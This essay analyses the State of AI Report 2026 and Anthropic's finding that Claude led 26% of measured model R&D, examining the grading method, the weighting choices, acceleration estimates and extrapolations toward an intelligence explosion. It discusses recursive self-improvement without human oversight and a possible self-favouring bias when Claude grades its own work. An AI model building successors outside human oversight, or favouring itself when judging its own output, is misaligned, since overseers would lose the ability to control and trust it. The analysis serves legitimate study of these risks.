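# The State of AI Report 2026 on AI automating AI research

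## What the report says about AI building AI

The State of AI Report is a yearly survey of artificial intelligence by Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital. It began in 2018 and covers research, industry, politics and safety. Each edition ends with predictions that Benaich grades a year later. The report is free to read, and its Creative Commons licence allows reuse with credit. The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026 and has 244 slides, according to PyTorchKR's summary for Korean software developers, *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026).

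In *State of AI Report 2026*, his essay launching the edition, Benaich (2026) reports that Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, led 26% of the company's measured model R&D work in August 2026. Model R&D is the research and engineering that goes into building a new AI model. Benaich also predicts that within twelve months a team of AI systems will outdo human-led research on models. The subtitle of the newsletter version, Benaich's *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026), opens with "AI is building AI".

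Benaich came to AI through a PhD in cancer research and computational biology, and he has invested in AI companies since 2013. He wrote the report with Ian Hogarth until 2022 and has been its only author since 2023. In *State of AI Report*, a reference page on the publication's website, he says his firm, Air Street, invests $500,000 to $10 million at a time in "AI-first" companies in the United States and Europe. He calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it, but his firm benefits when AI companies do well. In the launch essay he names five companies in which he has a stake: Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs, Odyssey and Profluent. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition, notes that he acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them.

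His argument about AI research relies mostly on figures from Anthropic, and he mentions no holding in the company. He calls automating AI research the branch of the field that excites him most, so it seems fair to read his choice of evidence as a well-informed enthusiast's.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Benaich counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three companies competing to build them in 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers track the loss, a number that reflects how well the raw model can compress the information in text and that falls as the model improves. In the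 second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. This teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

Both stages use compute, the computing power a company uses to train models, run them and test research ideas. Compute is expensive and there is never enough to test every idea, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

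That choice is part of research, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark distinguish from engineering in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out what to try next. One person may do both, but the distinction matters here because AI has advanced much further in carrying out work than in choosing what work to do.

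The AI systems that do this work are agents, which are AI models that work through a task over many steps. An agent uses tools such as a code editor and a computer cluster (a pool of linked machines), and looks at the result of each action before deciding what to do next. Anthropic describes a case from its own operations in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to a single obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days.

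An agent's performance depends on the software around its model as well as on the model itself. Benaich cites a controlled study in which researchers changed the tools, context and feedback available to the model GLM-5.1 without changing the model. Its success rate on 100 real programming problems rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. So AI can help make better AI by improving the software around a model, without anyone training a new one. Benaich expects many of today's weaknesses to disappear as models and the software around them improve together and, he adds in parentheses, "build themselves".

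Agents still do poorly at research taste, which is the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic regards it as an area in which people keep an advantage, "for now". It gives three examples of assignments from a human career, each with less instruction and more choices left to the employee. A new employee is told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one designs an investigation into why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people consider what the team should build next quarter, and research taste is this kind of judgement applied to science.

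An AI system that had research taste as well as engineering skill might not need people at all. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people, and that the successor does the same. Anthropic writes, "We are not there yet," and adds that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. Its timeline starts with chatbots that supplied snippets of code (2023 to 2025), followed by agents that edited whole files, and then present-day agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, dated "20XX", agents build and train models themselves. Kaplan, one of the company's leaders, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because researchers are still unsure whether they can make AI systems reliably pursue the intended aims.

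### Benaich's argument

Benaich makes his case in three short paragraphs. He first claims that AI is "already helping build better AI", which is much milder than his subtitle, and supports this with the 26% figure. The corresponding share in February 2026 was under 1%.

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in mid-September 2026. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Anthropic offered the figure, along with measurements of how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute, as a way for outsiders to follow what happens inside AI labs.

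The 26% figure covers work that Claude led, meaning that it did most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic graded tasks on a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where no AI takes part, to AL5, where the AI works with no human involved. AI-led work is one step below the top. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Claude reached AL5 in none of the work that Anthropic measured.

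The word "measured" is just as important, since the index rests on a sample of model-building tasks that Anthropic drew from its internal records. The headline of the Chinese report leaves the word out, saying that Claude leads 26% of internal AI R&D work. PyTorchKR also omits it, in a table that uses the 26% as the representative number for the whole theme of AI progress. By contrast, according to PyTorchKR, Benaich's online companion to the slides accompanies nearly every number with a note on what it does not measure.

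Benaich adds that researchers set the tasks and supervise their execution. Even in the 26%, therefore, Claude works under human direction and supervision.

Benaich also writes that, according to Anthropic, the arrangement is accelerating development, and he links to Favaro and Clark's essay. Favaro and Clark do say that delegating work to AI is speeding up the company, based partly on how much code its engineers write. A typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code to the company's codebase each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The figures also stop before August. Benaich's sentence therefore combines evidence on who leads the work with earlier evidence on how much of it gets done, and the 26% doesn't measure speed.

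Benaich gives a small example: autoresearch, a program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. In it, an agent edits the code that trains a model, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the change if it helped. The agent repeats this overnight on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation. Benaich says that this automates "a useful part of research", but he concedes that "sustained, fully autonomous recursive improvement remains to be demonstrated".

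This is a large concession, because an agent that finds better training code for a small model has not improved itself, and a person has still decided what counts as better. Autoresearch and the 26% figure show that agents can take over long stretches of work toward a goal someone else has set, which is a real change from February, when Anthropic's index was near zero. Neither shows a system building a successor that then builds another, and people could remain in charge of the direction for a long time.

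Benaich ends the passage by saying he hopes agents will next develop scientific taste. He would like AI to shift scientific strategy the way AlphaGo shifted strategy in Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a world champion in 2016 with moves that expert players had not expected.

### The prediction

The edition contains nine forecasts for the following twelve months. The one on AI research, in Benaich's launch essay, is that an "autonomous AI team beats human-led model research on equal time and compute" while "setting its own agenda". The list of forecasts on the website, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), uses nearly the same wording.

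Almost every phrase in this sentence makes the standard harder to meet. The AI team has to be autonomous, a condition that none of the work in Anthropic's index met. It has to compete with "human-led" research, which most naturally means researchers with AI assistance, since the people who lead research at AI companies now use agents all day. Both sides get equal time and compute, so the AI team can't win merely by running more experiments on more machines. The contest is in model research, which is research into how to build better models, so a good placing in a programming or data-science competition might not count. The AI team must also choose its own questions. Benaich says this is the point of the exercise, because the result would help show whether models can have better research taste than the best researchers.

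The figure that rose from under 1% to 26% could reach 100% without fulfilling the prediction, because people might still be setting every task. The prediction also does not require recursive self-improvement. A team of agents could win one fair comparison with a human-led group and still be unable to produce a successor to the model it runs on.

Two other predictions on the list are related. One is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade. Such an agent would be improving through experience instead of through its developers' next training run. The other is simply "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but the entry includes no definition or test. The forecast about model research is much more useful than "AGI 2027" because it specifies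 an opponent and the conditions of the contest.

### Where readers of the evidence disagree

Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, a rising AI share of the work need not mean that models improve faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. As a rough illustration, suppose the 26% is a share of working time, which it may not be, and that AI cuts that time to zero. The other 74% takes as long as before, so the whole process finishes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the work that people still lead, or smaller if everyone is waiting for compute. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

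A month after Benaich's report, the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) gave an outside estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI accounted for much of the change. This supports Benaich's reading better than the 26% figure does, because it concerns pace. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this material allowed several interpretations. Outsiders cannot yet check how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from other changes at the company that year.

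The other disagreement is about whether AI can learn to pick a research direction. Faster progress on well-specified tasks may reveal little about this, because somebody has already decided what to do in those tasks. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce this ability, though it suspects that research taste may turn out like explaining a joke, which models failed at for a time and then learned. Benaich sees a problem with the material models would have to learn from. He argues in Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history* that published papers leave out the rejected options and dead ends, and that even a laboratory that records all five experiments it considered will know the result of only the one it ran.

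## How Anthropic measured that Claude leads 26% of its model R&D

The 26% comes from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026. The index describes how a company makes its models, whereas most published numbers about AI models describe what a finished model can do, such as its score on a set of programming problems. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean account of the release, explains that outsiders who know what goes into a model as well as what comes out have a better chance of estimating when the next one will arrive and how capable it will be. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, who wrote Anthropic's post, propose that other AI companies measure themselves in the same way. Jack Clark set the direction of the research.

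### Epoch AI's inventory of research tasks

Anthropic took its grades from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho had published three months earlier. The three wanted to know how close AI is to doing AI research itself, and they thought forecasters were relying on whatever was easiest to measure, such as compute and benchmarks. Forecasters who use compute still have to guess how much of it would match a top researcher, and benchmarks leave out much of the job. For example, an agent that can adjust a small language model may be unable to coordinate five projects in a million lines of code with no clear test of success.

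Economists who study automation usually start from a list of the tasks that make up a job. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations. The closest one to AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That task covers nearly everything an AI engineer does, so researchers can't use it to tell which parts AI has taken over.

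Denain and colleagues therefore wrote their own inventory of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers running training and deploying AI systems. It has three parts, each with its own list of tasks: monitoring runs in progress, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests reliable.

Anthropic split a task when it judged that AI would plausibly automate two parts of it at very different times. For example, a single entry called "run an experiment" that covered both writing the code and choosing what to test would get a middling grade, which would hide that AI was good at one and poor at the other. Anthropic made the finest divisions around research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree most about those tasks.

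They rated every task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it, and they call the ratings "quite subjective". They suggested that companies could get better evidence by surveying their own researchers or by sorting internal logs of AI use by task. Anthropic's index is closer to the second method, since it starts from records of what people at the company were working on.

### The six automation levels

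The table paraphrases Epoch AI's definitions and applies them to one made-up task. The task is to find out why the loss suddenly jumped during a training run, when it should have been falling.

| Level | Who does the work | The same task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing. | An engineer reads the logs, finds a corrupted batch of data and restarts the run. |
| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking something up or polishing text. | The engineer asks Claude what an error message means and does the rest alone. |
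| AL2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task. A person mostly drives and reviews everything. | Claude writes a script that plots the loss for each source of data. The engineer chose the plot, checks the script and finds the cause. |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction. A person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. | The engineer has Claude test three suspected causes, reads each result and chooses the repair. |
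| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. | The engineer asks Claude to find out why the loss jumped and fix it. Claude finds the bad data and prepares a repair, which the engineer approves. |
| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. | Claude notices the jump, repairs the data and restarts the run without anyone stepping in. |

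The levels describe who does the work in practice, which can differ from what the AI can do. If an engineer has to approve every repair, the task stays at AL4 even if the engineer has never rejected one. A company that requires people to approve changes to its training code would record no AL5 work there, however good its model was, and could reach AL5 immediately by dropping the rule. Anthropic's report of no AL5 work could therefore reflect its own caution, Claude's limits, or both.

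The 26% figure depends on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, which is blurry. An engineer who writes one line and leaves Claude to work has clearly made a high-level request. But if the engineer adds two paragraphs about likely causes, checks in every twenty minutes and once tells Claude to try something else, the work could fit either level. Two careful graders could reasonably disagree about many such cases.

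### From 15,000 tasks to one percentage

According to IT之家, Anthropic first sampled about 15,000 model R&D tasks from July 2026, using internal work records, Slack and other documents. It then sorted them into 542 nodes at several levels of detail. The finest level has 378 types of task, with an average of about 40 sampled tasks each. The list is roughly six times as detailed as Epoch AI's.

Next, Claude investigated how people at the company carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, then used this evidence to assign the automation levels.

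In the August results, more than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above. Since 26% was at AL4 and none was at AL5, more than 64% was at AL3 and less than 10% was at AL0, AL1 and AL2 combined. In a typical piece of model R&D at Anthropic, Claude therefore did large parts of the task while a person directed it closely. This may describe daily work at the company better than the 26% figure does.

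The jump from under 1% to 26% since February probably looks more abrupt than the change in daily practice was. The threshold at AL4 may be part of the reason, because a share above a threshold can grow quickly when a lot of work sits just below it. If the whole change came from tasks that moved from AL3 to AL4, the average level would have risen by only about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 5. Moving up that one level still matters, because an engineer who only has to set the aim and check the result can supervise several agents at once, which is hard to do when each one needs close direction.

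### What the 26% is a share of

Readers can't tell from the press coverage whether a ten-minute repair counts as much as a month-long investigation in the 26% figure. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) gives the 26% as a share of measured work and the 90% as a share of tasks, as if the two were interchangeable. IT之家's description of the method ends with the judge's grades and mentions no weights.

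An invented example shows how much this could matter. A small team does ten tasks. The hours are how long each task would take a person without AI, and the importance points are the team leader's guess at how much each task affects the final model.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Hours each | Importance points each | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing scripts that load data | 5 | 1 | 1 | AL4 |
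| Building and running small experiments | 4 | 5 | 5 | AL3 |
| Deciding which training recipe to scale up | 1 | 25 | 75 | AL2 |

The tasks add up to 50 hours and 100 importance points. The same grades then give four different results.

| Weighting | AI-led share | Share at AL3 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Every task counts equally | 50% | 90% |
| Every kind of task counts equally | 33% | 67% |
| By hours | 10% | 50% |
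| By importance | 5% | 25% |

Weighting by hours can also raise the figure. If each script took ten hours to repair, the AI-led share by hours would be 53%, slightly more than the share by count. The effect depends on whether AI leads the short tasks or the long ones, and agents have been taking on longer tasks.

Weighting tasks by hours also causes a problem because automation reduces the hours people spend on them. Suppose the engineer now spends six minutes supervising each script repair. The five repairs would take half an hour, or about 1% of the team's new total if everything else takes as long as before. An index weighted by the hours people spend would therefore give AI-led work less weight as AI took over more of it. To avoid this, Anthropic would have to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, which is hard for work that nobody does by hand any more.

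Weighting tasks by importance bears most directly on whether AI could take over research into models, but it is also the hardest weighting to apply, because people often learn only months later which decisions mattered. Counting tasks is easier, but the count depends on how people divide up their work. A team that recorded five small AI-led repairs as one task would lower its AI-led share without changing its work.

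### The comparison with February

Much of the excitement about the 26% comes from how low the figure was in February. Anthropic drew its sample of tasks from July, so it needed some way to grade work from five months earlier. IT之家 reports the February figure without saying how it was measured, and two methods seem possible. Anthropic could have taken the July list and looked up how people did each kind of task in February, or it could have drawn a new sample from February's records.

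Using the July list holds the tasks constant, which is usually good practice but makes the comparison less reliable when AI is changing the tasks themselves. Some of July's work may have barely existed in February, and some of February's work may have disappeared. Old records may also contain little about how much an engineer used AI, because nobody wrote them with this index in mind. If the judge needed clear evidence before grading a task as AI-led, thin records would lower the February figure and make the rise look steeper.

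Because each month has a fresh sample, the mix of tasks can change, and the AI-led share can rise without AI taking over any task from a person. For example, people at a company might do 100 tasks in February, none of them AI-led. In August they might do the same 100 tasks in the same way, while agents do another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before, such as extra tests and speculative small experiments. The AI-led share would then have risen from zero to 35 out of 135, or 26%.

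A reader made a similar objection on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, before the index existed. The reader called "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless way to measure acceleration, because it ignores that AI changes what work a company does. "Useless" seems too strong to me for the index as a whole, since the extra 35 tasks may be worth doing and AI did lead them. But the comment is a valid criticism of reading the 26% as labour saved.

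Later editions will face the same difficulty. If Anthropic keeps grading the July 2026 list, it will miss kinds of work that appear afterwards. Agents will do some of that work, but people will do some too, such as checking what a large group of agents did overnight. If Anthropic redraws the list each time, a change in the index could come from the new list. Statisticians who track consumer prices have a similar problem because the goods people buy keep changing, and one of their remedies would work here too. Anthropic could grade both the old and new lists for one period and publish both results. Epoch AI warns of a more basic limit, which is that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list of human tasks would then miss the most important work.

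### Claude as the judge of Claude

Anthropic used Claude both to investigate the tasks and to grade them, which is understandable given how much reading a sample of 15,000 requires. If it were a simple random sample with each task counted equally, chance alone would move a result of 26% by only about 0.7 percentage points either way. The main concern is systematic error, which a larger sample would not reduce.

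The judge might be lenient. Suppose it wrongly rates one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and makes no other mistakes. If 90% of tasks are at AL3 or above and the true AI-led share is x%, the reported figure is x + 0.1 × (90 − x) = 26, so x is about 19. This modest bias would have added about seven points to the reported share.

The February figure is some evidence against this. A judge with that bias would also have found AI-led work in February. Even if AL3 had made up only 30% of the work then, the error alone would have produced a reported share of 3%, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. So a constant bias of this size can't explain the result, provided that the same judge graded both months in the same way. However, the judge may err more often on tasks closer to the border, and many more tasks may have been close to it by August.

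The records could also bias the index. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than the equivalent human work. An agent that runs forty experiments leaves a record of every command, while a researcher who spends an afternoon thinking, then tells a colleague over lunch that the whole approach is wrong, may leave no record. An investigator that works from documents will therefore tend to see the agent's contribution more clearly than the researcher's, and the contributions it misses will often be matters of research taste.

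It is unclear whether Anthropic wanted a high number or a low one. A high figure would help it sell Claude and add urgency to the call it had just made for the industry to slow down. But news that AI is close to running its own development could also bring regulation that the company might not welcome. These incentives are a reason to want an outside grader, though they aren't evidence that anyone adjusted the result.

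### Outside checks and later figures

According to Park, Anthropic held a workshop at which outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements. That can improve the design of an index, but it doesn't establish whether the judge's grades are right. To check the grades, people who know the work would have to grade a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers, then compare their grades with the judge's. The most useful number to publish would be how often they and the judge disagree about AL3 and AL4.

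Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the index. This would address the most obvious weakness, that the public sees a percentage but none of the 15,000 tasks behind it. Park says outside verification of the index would require a method that companies share and a test of the judge by a third party or by another company's model.

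A judge from another company would be especially informative. If a model from Google or OpenAI read the same evidence and also put about 26% at AL4, there would be much less reason to worry that Claude favours itself. Both judges would still be relying on evidence that Claude had collected, which might be incomplete. An evaluator inside the company could check this by interviewing the engineers who did a few dozen of the tasks. METR had some of this access when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn, but it was studying how fast the company's models were improving.

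A shared method matters even if every grade is correct, because two companies that work in the same way could report 20% and 40% if they divided their work differently or drew the boundary of AL4 differently. Until other companies adopt the index, the 26% is best compared with Anthropic's own later results.

The August figure seems to be the latest. Anthropic's post of 4 December, by Kaplan, reports pretraining loss instead. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published his company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 in November. Pachocki suggested that each company set limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss is easier to measure precisely than an automation level because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who led a task, but it describes the raw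 model and can't be used to work out who built it.

### Other measures of automation

Before the index, Anthropic relied partly on surveys of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the R&D section of the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey results cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and how they were framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. The index avoids several of these problems because it covers thousands of tasks, divides them finely and doesn't depend on how productive people feel.

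In that review, METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. This criticism applies to the index too. The zero at AL5 doesn't mean that little has changed, because a company with all of its work at AL4 would also report zero there, even though its research might be progressing very fast.

Chan and colleagues proposed a broader set of fourteen metrics in March 2026, six months before the index came out. The metrics fall into four groups: experiments on AI systems, staff surveys, operational data such as time use, and facts about the organisation such as headcount. They track how far automation has gone, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics are most useful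 in combination. Joe Kwon is an author of both this paper and Epoch AI's inventory.

None of the fourteen is quite the same as Anthropic's index, but several would supply what it lacks.

| Metric proposed by Chan and colleagues | What it would add to the 26% |
|---|---|
| Researchers' time on each activity, from time-tracking software | A basis for weighting by hours, and a sign of whether people are moving from doing work to checking it |
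| AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as research priorities and large training runs | A view of the few tasks that matter most |
| Share of AI-generated code and analyses with defects, by level of oversight | Whether the work that AI leads is any good |
| Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing people or adding to what they do |
| Compute as a share of all R&D spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to machines |
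| List of actions that AI may take without approval | Whether a zero at AL5 comes from company rules |
| Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result |

Chan and colleagues consider headcount and the share of spending on compute relatively straightforward to measure, since the companies already have the data. Tracking defects takes more effort, because someone has to label which outputs came from AI and check later which ones failed. Companies may also regard some of the figures as commercial secrets. The paper suggests sharing those only with auditors or government officials, or combining them into industry-wide totals.

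Anthropic's September post already covers one item from the paper, the distribution of compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety research received 6% of all AI R&D compute and 12% of the compute for AI-led AI R&D. Taken at face value, these figures mean that safety compute was twice as likely as R&D compute overall to go to AI-led work. This bears on one of the paper's main worries, that AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. One week of data from one company can't settle whether that is happening, and Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so these shares are a poor guide to total effort.

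The comparison between AI alone, people alone and mixed teams would add the most. As EconoTimes notes, Anthropic's figures describe Claude's role and do not compare its performance with human researchers'. Claude could lead a task because it does the job better than an engineer would, or because it does it slightly worse at a hundredth of the cost. A controlled comparison could show which, but it would be expensive, because the organisers would have to recruit skilled researchers, set rules for how people and AI work together, and give every team matching tasks. Chan and colleagues add that the outcome would depend on the tasks chosen, because ambiguous problems that take a long time favour mixed teams, while well-defined ones that can run in parallel favour AI working alone.

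## The case that AI research will soon run itself

Some forecasters think the rise from under 1% to 26% is an early stage of a process that speeds itself up. Researchers use today's model to help build the next one. The next model is more capable, so they hand it more of the work, and the model after that arrives sooner. This can continue without any company deciding to automate research, as long as researchers keep delegating whatever the newest model can do.

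Suppose, for illustration, that the first generation of models in such a loop takes twelve months to build, and that each generation cuts the time for the next by a quarter. The second then takes nine months and the third less than seven. The first five generations take about three years instead of five, and if nothing interrupted the process, any number of further generations would fit into the following year. Forecasters call this an intelligence explosion.

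The loop depends on researchers delegating more to AI each time, and so far they have been able to. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) cites METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by spring 2026.

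Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, which could slow or stop the loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* weighs this against the gains from adding AI researchers. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress speeds up if doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency again, and fades if it less than doubles it. Forethought compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, and concluded that progress would probably speed up, perhaps producing far better systems within months on a fixed amount of compute. But this applies to systems that can already do all the research, so it doesn't help much in predicting when such systems will arrive.

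Revenue may add a second feedback loop. Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. By his count, frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and early 2026 was on course for 8 times.

### Cotra's estimate of how much AI helps researchers

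In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra gives the most detailed argument that the loop has already started. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and has not seen the redacted evidence. She uses METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before to infer the uplift, or how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it.

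A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by how efficiently the company's algorithms use that compute. Suppose that more compute and better algorithms used to contribute one doubling each per year. For the overall pace to double, the total must rise from two doublings to four. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms had instead contributed two doublings for every one from compute, the total would have to rise from three to six, and the contribution from algorithms from two to five, which is 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because she is unsure how large the speedup is and how much of it comes from AI.

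Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so labour is only one of the inputs to better algorithms. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on several inputs. Each input has an exponent that reflects its importance. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the formula is:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

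Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only √2, or about 1.4. With the same experiment compute, a company needs 2² = 4 times the labour to double the pace and 3² = 9 times to triple it. Cotra therefore estimates an uplift of about 4 to 9.

She then adjusts for diminishing returns. A company that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She doesn't give a calculation for this step, but a simple one shows how large the adjustment could be. Ignoring any growth in experiment compute, suppose that Anthropic used to have to double its research labour each year to keep its algorithms improving steadily. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to grow by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, each year. Hiring still doubles it, so AI has to supply the remaining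 factor of about 2.8 a year, or 1.7 every six months. An uplift that starts at 6.25 would have to reach about 10.5 after six months. Cotra's estimate is about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

She compares the speedup to a "time warp bubble" in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She warns against picturing each researcher as a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped the company up this much.

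The equal weighting of labour and compute drives the result. The table shows the uplift before any adjustment for diminishing returns.

| Weight on labour | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 50% (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 30% | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about 12, which is close to her answer. This somewhat supports equal weights, though people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

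If Anthropic's automation index is a fair guide to working time, an uplift of 10 looks high. Even if Claude had cut the time for 26% of the work to zero, people would have to finish the rest more than seven times as fast as before, and they directed most of that work closely. This is still possible, since the index is for August and Cotra's estimate is for the autumn.

Cotra expects the uplift to keep rising as models improve, and writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI that is better than people at nearly everything) within a year. But under her formula, raising the uplift from 10 to 40 would only double the pace of algorithmic progress if experiment compute stays the same. Uplift in the formula grows with the square of that pace, so today's uplift looks large and each further increase adds less to the pace.

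### Extending the 26%

A simpler way to estimate a date is to extend a line through Anthropic's figures. This calculation assumes the February share was exactly 1%.

In a straight-line projection, the AI-led share rises by 25 percentage points every six months, passing 50% in February 2027 and reaching 100% about a year later.

An S-curve starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off, as the spread of a new technology often does. In the simplest S-curve, the odds grow by the same factor each month. The odds that Claude led a given piece of work were 1 to 99 in February and 26 to 74 in August, so they grew about 35-fold, or by a factor of 1.8 each month. If this continued, the share of work led by Claude would have passed 50% in October 2026.

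An S-curve can level off below 100%. If people have to lead about 40% of the work for some lasting reason, the curve would level off at 60% and could still pass through both of Anthropic's figures.

| Curve | Share in December 2026 | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 43% | February 2027 | Late 2027 | Early 2028 |
| S-curve levelling off at 100% | 79% | October 2026 | Early 2027 | About June 2027 |
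| S-curve levelling off at 60% | 54% | November 2026 | Never | Never |

The straight line and the first S-curve reach 99% eight months apart, and the second S-curve never reaches it. All three fit the data perfectly, because two numbers are enough to determine a straight line, or an S-curve once someone has chosen where it levels off. That leaves no data to test them. A reading for December would help a great deal, because the curves are already far apart by then.

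The S-curve also depends heavily on the February figure, which Anthropic gives only as "under 1%". If the true share was 0.1%, the first S-curve would reach 99% in February 2027, almost four months earlier, while the straight line would move by less than a month.

In his own extrapolation, Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The straight line and the first S-curve are both consistent with his mid-2027 date, with AI-led shares of roughly two-thirds and 99%, respectively, at that point. But full automation requires work at AL5, and Anthropic found none. Because the AL5 share has stayed at zero, there is no growth rate to extend, and any date for full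 automation depends on an assumption about how soon AL5 follows AL4.

Todd had somewhat more than two numbers to work from, since Anthropic published a graph of how the share at each level has changed over time. More data points from the same months would make it clearer how steep the curve is, but they would help much less in estimating where it levels off, because S-curves with quite different ceilings look alike near the bottom.

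### The AI Futures Project's dates

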